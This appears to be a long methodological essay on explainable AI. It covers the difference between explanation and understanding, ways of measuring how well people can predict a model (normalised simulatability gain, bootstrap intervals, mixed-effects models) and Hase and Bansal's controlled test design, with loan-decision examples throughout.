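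Their disagreement with Erasmus and colleagues is partly about the meaning of "explanation". One side would say that the refused applicant has an explanation she doesn't understand, and the other that she has no explanation yet. Both accept that her understanding depends on her as well as on the bank's email, so neither supports the claim that the email made her understand anything.

Broniatowski tries to specify what is missing by separating explanation from interpretation, much as NIST's 2023 framework does. An explanation, in his sense, is an account of the mechanism, close to a formal artefact. His distinction comes from fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory that people store information both as exact detail and as a simple gist, and prefer to decide by the gist. Suppose a program rejects someone's application to rent a flat. The explanation lists the coefficients of a formula and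 shows that the applicant's total falls below a threshold. The interpretation is that she has no rental history, so she can see that she needs to build one. An analyst could reach this conclusion from the coefficients by finding the largest contribution, but most applicants could not. Broniatowski concludes that people who call simple models inherently interpretable assume readers have enough data-science training to understand linear models, trees and rule lists.

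This objection is stronger against some artefacts than others. The coefficients of a rental formula mean little until someone multiplies them by the applicant's details and compares the results. But if the bank writes its rule in English, as "a high income, and either no debt or a guarantor", an applicant with a high income and a debt can probably see that she should clear the debt or find a guarantor.

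Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, put the missing elements into the definition of explainability. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, write that definition as

Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Context),

where the vertical bar means "given" and the result of the reasoning is understanding. Nobody can calculate anything with this formula, but it shows what step 3 leaves out. In the loan case, transparency is the published rule. Context includes how the bank uses the rule and what the applicant already knows, such as whether a parent's promise to repay counts as a guarantee. Reasoning is the work of getting from the rule to an answer about her own case.

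Users can reason incorrectly about a model even when it is fully transparent. Sokol and Vogt cite a study by Bell and colleagues in which people tended to assume that the first question in a decision tree was the most important, which is not always true. Users may also have no context for interpreting the model. A linear formula with five terms is transparent, but it will mean little to anyone if a neural network computes each term from a photograph.

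When a decision tree is too large to read, a program can do part of the reasoning for the user. Sokol and Vogt suggest that it compare two neighbouring leaves, which are the endpoints where the tree gives its outputs, and tell the user which change would move her from one to the other. This gives her a short, true statement about the model. The statement is post-hoc in the sense that a separate procedure generates it, but it is as faithful as the tree itself.

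The subtitle of their paper calls transparency "necessary but insufficient" for comprehensibility. They argue convincingly that it is insufficient, but less convincingly that it is necessary. They accept that a program can produce true statements such as "with no debt, the bank would have approved you" without access to the model's internals, though each statement covers only one case. Someone who saw enough of these statements might learn to predict the model without seeing how it works. Experiments would be needed to show whether people can do this.

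Mueller and colleagues cite the computer scientist Tim Miller, who reviewed research on how people explain things to one another, among those who stress that good explanations are contrastive: they address why something happened, why something else didn't, and what would happen if the facts were different. A refused loan applicant may want to know why the bank approved her neighbour, who earns the same and also has a debt. The answer is that the neighbour has a guarantor. The bank's rule implies this answer, along with the answers to every other comparison she could make, but showing her the rule doesn't identify the one she asked for. People may also prefer a clear but incomplete explanation to a full one, so the complete model may not always be the best thing to show them.

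### When the artefact may be enough

Defenders of step 3 can reply that every explanation assumes something about its audience. A physics textbook explains why the sky is blue even though a small child can't follow it. By this reasoning, a loan officer who knows what the bank means by "guarantor" and understands "and" and "or" may need only the rule.

The critics largely accept this. Sokol and Vogt call small trees and short linear formulas inherently interpretable for people with the relevant technical and domain knowledge. Broniatowski expects technical experts to get more out of such models than other readers. Rudin notes that doctors have written hundreds of scoring systems by hand, in which they add a few points for each symptom or risk factor. Rudin and colleagues say that these systems are small enough to memorise. A doctor who uses one every day is unlikely to need someone to explain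 it to her.

But the reply narrows the conclusion from "anyone who receives the artefact has an explanation" to "anyone with this training who receives an artefact of this size has one", so the developer now has to say which training and what size. Even expertise in the field may not be enough. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* that experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand explanation methods they helped design.

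Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, complain that researchers switch between a technical and an everyday sense of the word. They imagine a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the software read its sensors, the passenger wants to know that the car was trying to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. A log of the computation could satisfy the developer and would be an explanation in the technical sense. But if the manufacturer then announced that its car "explains its decisions", the passenger and the court would reasonably expect answers to their own questions.

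Erasmus and colleagues can answer this because they separate explanation from understanding. On their view, the log explains the crash, but most people can't understand it, so someone should produce a more understandable version. That is clearer than saying that the car is "not explainable". It also removes the supposed conflict between accuracy and explainability, since a larger model is harder to understand but not harder to explain. The distinction works well as long as people keep to it. It fails when a developer proves that an explanation exists in Erasmus and colleagues' sense and a customer takes this to mean that users will understand the product.

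Rudin has a different defence, because her main claim is comparative. She wants banks and courts to use readable models instead of black boxes with separate explanations. That advice could be right even if many people misread rules. A reader who misunderstands a true rule can reread it and find her mistake, but a reader who correctly understands a false approximation has nothing in front of her to show that it is false. This is a good reason to publish the rule, but it doesn't show that readers will go back and check.

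In some settings an accurate record may be worth having regardless of who understands it. US credit regulations, as Broniatowski quotes them, require a lender that rejects an applicant to disclose the principal reasons and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". This requirement applies to the statement itself, and an artefact that is exactly true of the model would help a lender meet it. But the law's broader purpose is to help consumers, and that depends on whether they can use what they receive.

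### How often researchers test the claim on people

Suh and colleagues tried to count how many papers on explainable AI back up their claims with evidence from people. Over three months, they worked with a professional librarian to design a search of titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of published papers and preprints. The search found 18,254 papers from the past decade on explainable, interpretable or transparent AI, excluding reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English. They then narrowed the search to the 253 papers whose title or abstract also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback". Three people with a background in the field checked whether each one reported any experiment with people that tested the proposed method.

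They set aside 16 of the 253 papers as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 (54%) reported some evaluation with people. Those 128 are 0.7% of the original 18,254 papers, hence the "Fewer Than 1%" in the title.

The 0.7% is probably much too low as an estimate for the whole field. The narrower search looked for "human", "user" or a similar word just before "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "validation", "feedback" or "interview". It did not include "study", so a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study" never reached the scorers and was counted as untested. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. But they also cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues, which found that one in five of 300 papers from leading AI conferences evaluated the method with users. Those conferences may not be typical, but a difference that large suggests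 the search missed many studies.

The 54% figure is more informative because people read those papers one by one. The papers' titles or abstracts used words that suggest human involvement, yet nearly half reported no human evaluation. One reason the scorers noted was that a paper claimed to be "explainable-by-design" and therefore to need no experiments with people. This is the numbered argument without the reader premise. Other papers treated training data that came from humans as evidence about users.

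Not all 128 evaluations tested understanding, either. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some had only two or three experts. Many used students in place of the pilots, doctors or security analysts the method was meant for. Many only asked participants whether they found the output explainable, or had them choose between it and an obviously worse alternative. Such approval is weak evidence, because people are easy to satisfy. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, which found that people accept empty information if it has the grammatical form of an explanation. Fewer than 128 papers must therefore have checked whether readers could predict a model, but Suh and colleagues did not count them.

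### What each version of the claim predicts

"The output of this model is an explanation" can mean several things, and these meanings lead to different expectations about what people will do.

| Claim | What it predicts about people | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The artefact is an accurate record of how the model reached its output | Nothing | An input on which the artefact is false of the model |
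| Anyone who receives the artefact understands the model | Untrained readers predict the model much better with the artefact than without it, and further help adds little | Untrained readers gain little, or gain much more once someone works through the consequences for them |
| Readers with a stated training need only the artefact | Those readers predict accurately from the artefact alone | They still make many errors, or extra help improves their answers a lot |
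| Transparency is not enough | With the same artefact, accuracy depends on what readers know and on how much help they get | Accuracy is high for all kinds of readers, with or without help |
| A readable model serves people better than an explained black box | Readers predict the readable model better than others predict an equally accurate black box from its post-hoc explanation | The two groups do equally well, or the second does better |

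An experiment on the loan rule could distinguish between most of these claims. Researchers would ask loan officers and members of the public what the bank would decide if an applicant with a guarantor took on a debt. Some participants would see no explanation, some the rule, and some the rule with a worked comparison between two applicants. If the comparison helped the public but not the officers, this would be evidence for the claim about trained readers and against the claim about anyone who receives the artefact. Rudin's remark about judges suggests another test, in which participants read a short rule list and say which relevant facts it ignores.

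The claim about trained readers and the claim that transparency is not enough can both be true, since the second allows that some readers already have the knowledge they need. How much training a reader needs for a model of a given size is still an open question. The same loan officer might perfectly predict the output of a rule with three conditions but do no better than chance with a tree with 500 leaves.

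## Choosing what to measure and calculating the gain

A researcher testing whether a loan officer can predict the output of a three-condition rule or a 500-leaf tree first has to decide what to record. There are four main options.

| Outcome | What the loan officer does | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction accuracy | Says what the model will decide for each applicant | She can anticipate the model on cases like these |
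| Rating | Scores the explanation for clarity or helpfulness | She likes it and may be willing to read more |
| Confidence | Says how sure she is of each prediction | Nothing by itself, but next to accuracy it shows whether she knows when she may be wrong |
| Task performance | Makes her own lending decisions with the model's advice | She and the model together decide well |

### Predicting the model

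Prediction accuracy is the most direct test of simulatability, but people can score well without understanding the model. If a model labels film reviews as positive or negative and is right 90% of the time, anyone who reads the reviews carefully and judges for themselves will predict its labels about 90% of the time. Only the reviews that the model gets wrong can distinguish these people from someone who knows how it works.

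People can also rely on a cue that happens to correlate with the real one. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, showed each of 1,250 people a social media feed ranked by one of 25 algorithms. After practicing with feedback, participants predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher and described how they thought it worked. About 8% of them got at least 80% right even though their descriptions matched the algorithm weakly or not at all. Two people whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns had near-perfect scores because they predicted that posts 15 to 17 days old would rank lower. They would have failed on any set of posts in which age and pronouns weren't correlated.

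Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, found a similar mismatch. Their participants predicted how a simulated AI would classify curves, using highlighting that showed which part of each curve had determined its classification. Of the 51 people who saw fully correct highlighting, 23 correctly predicted the AI's classification of at least 80% of the test curves. Only 12 of those 23 could say that the classification depended on a peak or a dip. Nine named something else and two named nothing. Some of these 11 may have learned the pattern without being able to put it into words, so asking people for the rule is a useful second check but can't replace asking them for predictions.

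Accuracy can also understate what a person understands. Suppose the bank gives 17 points for a high income, subtracts 8 for a debt, adds 6 for a guarantor and approves anyone with at least 14. An officer who knows these rules but miscalculates 17 − 8 + 6 as 13 will predict a refusal, and the researcher will score her the same as someone who guessed wrong. Giving her a calculator or checking her working would show the difference. If the bank claims that staff can predict the model in their heads, though, the slip should count against that claim. Such slips were rare among Popowski and colleagues' participants, since those who gave a completely correct description of their algorithm predicted 97.5% of its rankings. But nearly everyone who gave a good description had an algorithm based on a single idea, such as "most likes", which needs no arithmetic, so the result provides little evidence about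 weighted formulas.

### Ratings and confidence

Baer and colleagues also asked participants how much they agreed with five statements, including that they understood how the AI worked. The five answers correlated strongly with each other (0.65 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect correlation) but only weakly with prediction accuracy (0.24 at most). The group whose highlighting overlapped the right stretch of the curve by just 55% correctly predicted 52.5% of the AI's decisions, about the same as tossing a coin. Yet 37% of that group agreed that they understood the AI. Hase and Bansal also found no evidence that people's ratings of explanations predicted whether they answered correctly.

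Ratings can also fail to show a benefit. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), people who received an AI helper's decisions with either of two kinds of explanation scored 82.5% and 81.5% on a classification task, compared with 78% for people with no helper. Yet the groups didn't differ significantly in how well they said they understood the AI. Their ratings may be accurate, since the help could have improved their answers without teaching them anything about the AI, but the ratings alone can't confirm this.

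Ratings can show whether people are likely to bother with an explanation, which matters because an unread explanation can't help anyone.

Confidence is informative only when the researcher compares it with correctness. In a pilot reported in *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026), 33 people tried to pick a bird's true species from four explanations that an image classifier had produced, one for each candidate species. With the classifier that the paper introduces, average confidence was 2.95 out of 4 for right answers and 2.32 for wrong ones. With a competing classifier, PDiscoFormer, it was 2.40 for right answers and 2.54 for wrong ones. Users of the paper's classifier could sensibly double-check the answers they felt unsure about, but this wouldn't help users of PDiscoFormer. A general rise in confidence can even be a warning sign. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations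 Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5 while accuracy rose by only 2 points.

### Making decisions with the model

A loan officer can usually see the model's decision on her screen, so she has to judge whether to follow it rather than predict it. The obvious measure is how often her final decision is right, and two other rates show where her errors come from. *From Text to Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong decisions that people follow, and under-reliance as the share of its right decisions that they don't follow.

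Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, tested whether an artificial prediction task (a proxy task) can stand in for real decisions. Their simulated AI judged from photographs whether fat made up more than a given share of a meal's nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. One kind of explanation showed four plates that the AI identified as similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, 102 people judged the meals themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, one kind in each half of the session.

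| | Four similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy task: predicted the AI correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Proxy task: preferred this version | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: preferred this version | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: right when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: right when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Since each question had only two possible answers, the last row means that over-reliance was 37% with the similar plates and 52% with the lists. This difference did not show up in prediction accuracy. People doing the real task preferred the lists, even though the lists led them to follow more of the AI's mistakes, while proxy-task participants preferred the similar plates. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

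They suspect that attention accounts for the contrast. Predicting the AI requires studying its explanation, but people making their own decision can skim or ignore it. They asked 11 people to think aloud during the real task, which probably made these participants pay closer attention. Eight preferred the similar plates, as the proxy-task participants had. This result is consistent with their suspicion, but the researchers recruited these participants separately and most were graduate students, so something other than attention could explain it.

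The experiment is a good reason not to infer better decisions from better predictions, but it is weaker evidence that predictions are useless. It compared only two explanations, too few to calculate how closely decision quality tracks prediction accuracy. The proxy task also showed participants the true fat content, so someone who assumed that the AI was always right would have scored 75%, well above the 64% that participants averaged with each explanation. Those scores may therefore be a poor measure of what either explanation taught people.

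Task performance is also an incomplete measure, because people can score well by accepting whatever the AI recommends. Participants judged 46% of the meals correctly with no AI, 68% with recommendations alone and 74% with recommendations and explanations. Anyone who accepted every recommendation without looking at the food would have got 75%. Researchers therefore need to measure separately how often people accept the AI's right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones.

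In the more recent bird pilot, Tomczyk and colleagues' own classifier scored highest on prediction, at 51.5% against 38.4% for Grad-CAM, which shows a heatmap of the regions that influenced the model. Grad-CAM scored highest when people judged whether the model was right, at 64.6% against 53.4%, where guessing would give about 50%. These results agree with the meal experiment, but the evidence is not strong. The 95% intervals for the two judgment scores overlap, and the prediction score is indirect because participants were trying to pick the true species and the researchers counted how often their choice matched the model's.

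*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), however, cites a 2019 study in which teams performed better when people accurately understood the AI's strengths and weaknesses, even though the AI was no more accurate. Knowing where a model tends to fail is close to being able to predict it, but someone can know that a model often mislabels desserts without knowing what label it will give a particular one.

Baer and colleagues call prediction "a minimal requirement" because explanations that can't support it in a simple, controlled setting are unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This argument is convincing when people have to anticipate the model, as an applicant does when she wonders whether to clear her debt, but less convincing when they have to catch its errors. In the meal experiment, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Someone shown four pictures of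 fries would notice that mistake even if they could never have predicted it.

Studies of real tasks are often less realistic than they sound. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how studies measure reliance on AI, reports that many use simulated systems and warns that results from crowd workers may not carry over to the people a system is meant for. The meal experiment used a simulated AI and participants recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowd-work site. Its task is still closer to a loan officer's work than a prediction test is, but the experiment doesn't show what loan officers would do.

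### Simulatability gain and its normalised form

For the claim that an explanation lets people predict a model, prediction accuracy is the right outcome, but a score of 80% is unimpressive if the same people would have got 79% without the explanation. Let A₀ be the share of correct predictions without the explanation and A₁ the share with it. Then

simulatability gain = A₁ − A₀.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the largest gain that was possible, which gives the normalised simulatability gain:

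NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

An NSG of 1 means people made no errors once they had the explanation. An NSG of 0 means the explanation didn't change their overall accuracy, and a negative NSG means it made their predictions worse. Negative values can be large. For example, a fall in accuracy from 90% to 60% gives −0.3/0.1 = −3. In Mayne and colleagues' tests, where language models did the predicting, NSG ranged from 0.11 to 0.37.

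The baseline, A₀, limits the gain. If people already predict 95% of a model's outputs, even a perfect explanation can add only 5 points. Hong and Roth's participants predicted a language model's answers to altered yes-or-no questions. The model's explanations raised their accuracy from 76% to 80% when a related word replaced a key term, and from 36% to 40% when the question reversed an underlying assumption. Both gains are 4 points, but NSG is 4/24, or about 17%, for the first kind of question and 4/64, or about 6%, for the second.

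The second kind also shows why a study should report the baseline along with the NSG. A score of 36% on yes-or-no questions is worse than chance. If those participants had tossed a coin instead, they would have gained 14 points, an NSG of about 22%, without understanding anything.

Normalising creates two other problems. When the baseline is high, the denominator is small, so a small change in score can change NSG a lot. Suppose one person gets 16 of 32 items right before seeing the explanation and 20 after, an NSG of 25%, while another goes from 31 to 30, an NSG of −100%. Their average NSG is about −38%, although together they improved from 47 to 50 correct out of 64. Pooling the answers first is better, and gives 3/17, or about 18%. The formula also assumes that perfect accuracy is possible. Baer and colleagues point out that some of their curves may have been ambiguous even to someone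 who applied the rule perfectly. If the best achievable score were 90%, people who rose from 80% to 90% would have an NSG of only 50%, even though they could not improve further.

A baseline can also be low by chance. A group that guesses badly in the first round will then probably do better in the second even without an explanation, which is called regression to the mean. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that their largest gains came from groups whose first-round accuracy was above average or within about a point of it.

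### A constructed example

In an invented example, forty people each predict a model's output on 32 items, then see explanations and predict again. Mean accuracy rises from 63% to 69%, which is about two more correct predictions per person. Some people improve much more and others get worse, so the individual gains have a standard deviation of 15 points.

- The gain is 69 − 63 = 6 points.
- NSG is 6 / (100 − 63) = 6/37, or about 16%. The explanations removed roughly a sixth of the errors.
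- The standard error, which measures how far the average gain would typically vary from one sample of 40 people to another, is 15/√40 ≈ 2.4 points.
- The 95% interval is the gain plus or minus about two standard errors, which gives 1.2 to 10.8 points, or about 1 to 11. (The exact multiplier for 40 people is 2.02.)

If researchers repeated the study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average gain. This interval excludes zero, so the improvement is unlikely to be due only to chance in who took part, but its size could be anywhere from trivial to substantial.

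With 12 people and the same mean and spread, the standard error is 15/√12 ≈ 4.3 points and the multiplier rises to 2.20. The interval then runs from about −3.5 to 15.5 points. This is compatible with a useful gain of 15 points as well as with a small loss, so the study is too small to show whether the explanations help. Even 40 people is on the low side, because if the true gain is 6 points, a researcher needs about 50 participants for an 80% chance of getting an interval that excludes zero.

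Dividing the ends of the first interval by 37 gives a rough range for NSG of 3% to 29%. This range treats the 63% baseline as exact, although it is also an estimate from 40 people.

### Why 1,280 answers are not 1,280 pieces of evidence

The calculation used one gain per person, although the participants gave 40 × 32 = 1,280 answers in each round. Treating all of these as independent would shrink the interval to about 2 to 10 points, which is too narrow because answers from the same person tend to be correlated. An officer who thinks that having a guarantor counts *against* an applicant will make the same mistake whenever a guarantor decides the case, and her tenth error adds little to what the researcher learned from her first. The standard deviation of individual gains in the invented data, about 15 points, is a sign of this correlation. It would be about 12 points if everyone had the same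 chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others.

Answers to the same item go together too. If all 40 people see the same applicants, and the explanation happens to give away one of the cases, the study gets 40 correct answers from one lucky choice of applicant. Using one gain per person doesn't help with this. The interval of 1 to 11 points describes what would happen with new people and *the same 32 items*, but a bank wants to know about new applicants as well. Suppose the explanation's true benefit varies from item to item with a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error becomes

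√(15²/40 + 12²/32) ≈ 3.2 points,

and the interval widens to about −0.4 to 12.4, which includes zero.

Researchers seldom know the variation between items in advance, but they can estimate its effect from the answers with a bootstrap, a method that imitates repeating the study by resampling its data:

1. Draw 40 people at random from the 40, putting each one back after the draw. Some people will appear twice or more and others not at all.
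2. Draw 32 items from the 32 in the same way.
3. Collect the drawn people's answers to the drawn items, keeping each person's before and after answers together, and recalculate the gain and the NSG.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Step 1 keeps or drops all of a person's answers together, so someone with an odd idea about guarantors counts as one person and not as 32 separate observations. Step 2 does the same for an unusually easy applicant. Step 3 also accounts for uncertainty in the baseline, since each repetition calculates NSG with its own A₀.

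Hase and Bansal resampled both people and items to calculate their 95% intervals, which extended roughly 9 to 13 points either side of the estimate even with 179 to 320 answers for each combination of explanation method and type of data. Tomczyk and colleagues resampled only people, keeping each person's answers together, so their intervals don't fully reflect how much the results could vary with different bird photographs.

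The main alternative is a mixed-effects model, a regression with a separate adjustment for each person and each item:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·E + u + v,

where p is the probability of a correct prediction, E is 1 with the explanation and 0 without it, u is higher for people who are good at the task, and v is higher for easy items. The explanation's effect is b. If the explanation helps some people or items more than others, b needs adjustments of its own. Popowski and colleagues used a model of this kind to compare types of algorithm, with a term for each participant but none for the posts or for the 25 individual algorithms. Their standard errors therefore make no allowance for having picked other algorithms of the same types.

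Neither method can make up for having very few people. Hase and Bansal had 39 completed tests spread over ten conditions, or about four per condition. A bootstrap can only resample those few tests, so even their wide intervals may understate how much the results would vary with other people.

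## Designing a test that isolates the effect of the explanation

A loan officer who predicts the bank's model better after reading an explanation may have improved for another reason. The explanation may have contained the answer, the examples that came with it may have taught her the pattern, or she may have got used to the task. Hase and Bansal designed their 2020 study to rule out several such causes. Later researchers have reused the design, and some have criticised it for not controlling for practice.

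### Four controls

Hase and Bansal kept the explained items separate from the test items. If a researcher shows the officer an applicant's SHAP scores and asks her to predict the decision for that same applicant, she can add the scores to the starting average and get the answer without knowing anything about the bank's rule. LIME has the same problem, because its display includes a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal name three earlier studies that tested people on the same items they had explained.

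They also measured how well people predicted the model after seeing the same examples without explanations. An officer who looks through sixteen applicants and the bank's decisions may notice that no low earner gets a loan. Without this baseline, researchers would credit the explanations with what she learned from the decisions.

Hase and Bansal balanced the test items by whether the model was right, so that people couldn't score well just by judging the items themselves. Their film-review model labelled 81% of reviews correctly but was wrong on half of the test items, so someone who judged every review correctly would match the model only half the time. However, scores on a balanced set don't measure how often people would predict the model correctly in ordinary use, where it makes far fewer mistakes.

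Finally, participants had to answer every item. If they can skip items, an explanation that covers very few cases can still score highly. "The bank refuses low earners" gives the bank's decision for four of the eight kinds of applicant, so an officer who answers only those four scores 100%. If she has to answer all eight and tosses a coin for the high earners, she averages 75%.

### How the two tests run

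The forward test has four phases:

1. The participant studies 16 examples, each with its true label and the model's output.
2. She predicts the model's output for 16 or 32 new items, depending on the time available, without looking back at the examples.
3. She returns to the same 16 examples, which now have explanations.
4. She predicts the same new items again.

The counterfactual test has two rounds and no separate learning phase. In each round, the participant sees 16 or 32 items, each with its true label, the model's output and an altered version, and predicts the model's output on the altered version. The second round adds an explanation of the model's output on each original item. An explanation that only restates this output does not help the participant predict, because the participant can already see the output and the model gives the same output on the altered version only half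 the time.

Hase and Bansal ran both tests on two kinds of data. The text data were excerpts from film reviews, which a neural network labelled positive or negative. The tabular data were records of individual adults, and the network predicted whether each earned more than $50,000 a year. They compared five methods:

- LIME showed five features with their weights.
- Anchor gave a short rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the model would very probably keep the same output.
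- Prototype used a modified network that classified each input by its most similar stored case, and showed participants that case.
- Decision Boundary showed a series of small edits that led to an input with the opposite output.
- Composite combined the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, because some explanations used conditional probabilities. They took the tests in person for $15 an hour. Two failed a screening test on the procedure and their explanation method, and Hase and Bansal excluded a third who finished implausibly fast. Ten students took a second test with a different dataset and method, bringing the total to 39 tests and 2,166 responses.

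### Two clear gains in twenty comparisons

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% intervals. The text and tabular columns combine both kinds of test, and the forward and counterfactual columns combine both kinds of data, so the same answers appear in both pairs of columns.

| | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy before explanations | 62.67% | 70.74% | 69.71% | 63.13% |
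| LIME | +0.99 ± 9.58 | +11.25 ± 8.83 | +5.70 ± 9.05 | +5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | +1.71 ± 9.43 | +5.01 ± 8.58 | +0.86 ± 10.48 | +5.66 ± 7.91 |
| Prototype | +3.68 ± 9.67 | +1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | +9.53 ± 8.55 |
| Decision Boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | +5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | +2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | +3.80 ± 11.09 | +0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | +7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only two of the intervals exclude zero, those for LIME on tabular data and Prototype in the counterfactual test. Measured against the average baselines, these gains correspond to an NSG of about 38% and 26%, which would be worth having if they are real. The other 18 results are inconclusive and don't show that the explanations fail. Composite's interval on text, for example, runs from about −7 to +15 points.

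If no method had any effect and the twenty comparisons were independent, one on average would still fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05, and two or more would do so about 26% of the time. The two halves of the table reuse the same answers, so the comparisons aren't independent and the true figure will differ somewhat. The p-values were 0.014 for LIME and 0.032 for Prototype. The standard Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0025 for all twenty or 0.005 for the ten in one half of the table, and neither result meets either threshold. I'd treat both results as good candidates for a larger study, not as established effects.

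Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME improved both forward and counterfactual prediction on tabular data, but the 11.25-point gain pools the two tests, so most of it could have come from one. The Prototype method changes the model as well as the explanation, so participants who used it were predicting a different network from everyone else.

Participants rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the model gave its output. On tabular data, Prototype had the lowest average rating (4.20) and LIME the highest (5.36). Composite was among the best rated on both text and tabular data but did not clearly improve predictions on either. In the counterfactual test, a rise in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 points in the chance of a correct answer on text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 on tabular data. A weak relationship between ratings and correct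 answers is therefore possible, but not one strong enough for ratings to replace the test.

### How an explanation fails on "bittersweet"

One item in the counterfactual test shows how hard the predictions could be. The model labelled the original review, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", as positive. It labelled the altered version, "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events", as negative. Only 7 of 13 responses were correct after participants had seen explanations, and accuracy did not rise above its first-round level for any method.

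Anchor gave one condition for the positive label, the word "bittersweet". The altered review doesn't contain that word, so the rule no longer applies and the reader can't use it to predict the new label. Sufficient reasons also don't help readers predict the label when an input doesn't meet their conditions.

LIME listed five words, each with a weight below 0.04, against a starting value of 0.91. The alteration had replaced three of them, but the weights were so small that a reader who trusted LIME would expect the label to stay positive. Decision Boundary showed an edited review that the model labelled negative, in which "sappy" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words also changed. The reader then had to guess whether "teary" would have the same effect as "sappy". Prototype showed a review of another film and marked no words as important.

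Explanations did better on "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", which the model labelled positive. The edit kept "funny" and "moment", the words LIME had marked as positive, and the label didn't change. With LIME or Prototype, 5 of 6 responses were correct, up from 3 of 6. Two extra correct answers are weak evidence, but the contrast makes sense because LIME's weights are easy to use when the edit keeps the words it marks. Hase and Bansal conclude that better methods will have to distinguish the factors that are sufficient for an output from those that are necessary.

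### Explanations that give away the answer

Researchers can't keep explained items and test items apart when they want to know whether a written explanation of one answer helps people predict that same answer. The explanation may then give away the answer, which is called leakage. For example, "The bank approved her because she has a guarantor" lets anyone predict the decision, even if the guarantor didn't affect it.

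Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction. For each item, a simulator (a person or another model) tries to predict the output from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both together. If the explanation alone is enough, the item counts as leaking. The gain on an item is 1 if the explanation turns a wrong prediction into a right one, −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 otherwise. The leakage-adjusted score, LAS, is

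LAS = ½ × (average gain on leaking items + average gain on non-leaking items).

Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak the model's answer and raise people's accuracy at predicting it by 10 points, while the other 10 mislead people and lower their accuracy by 30 points. The average gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 6 points, which looks like a success. Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) weights the two groups equally, so it is (10 − 30)/2 = −10 points.

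Hase and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They used the language model T5 as the simulator on two tasks for which people had already written explanations: answering common-sense questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another. About 85% of the human explanations leaked on the first task and 97% on the second. One of the systems they tested wrote its explanations without conditioning them on its own answer. On the sentence task, the simulator's accuracy with this system's explanations was high, at 93.72%, but LAS was −15.83 because the non-leaking explanations tended to mislead the simulator.

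Crowd workers also gave higher ratings to explanations that alone let T5 predict the answer. Hase and colleagues don't regard this leakage as a fault in itself, since good explanations often state or imply their conclusion. But its association with higher ratings is another reason to be wary of them.

The LAS correction for leakage has problems. When the three lead researchers took the simulator's role on 600 items, they judged that 87 of the 214 explanations T5 had classed as non-leaking did leak. A lucky guess also counts as leakage, and someone who learns nothing from an explanation will guess right a third of the time on a question with three options. LAS also gives the non-leaking items half the weight, however few they are. In a study with 32 items and a 97% leakage rate, a single item would probably determine half the score, so researchers with small human samples would do better to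 prevent leakage than to correct for it.

Baer and colleagues showed explanations during the test without giving away the answer. Their highlighting marked where on a curve the deciding feature lay, but not whether it was a peak or a dip, and its position was unrelated to the right answer. Participants had to look at the curve and apply what they had learned. A test can also safely show an explanation of the whole model, such as the bank's rule, because the reader still has to apply it to each applicant.

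### Working from memory

Hiding the explanations during the test prevents leakage, but it also means the test partly measures memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the 16 examples. A weak result could therefore mean either that the explanations were uninformative or that people forgot them.

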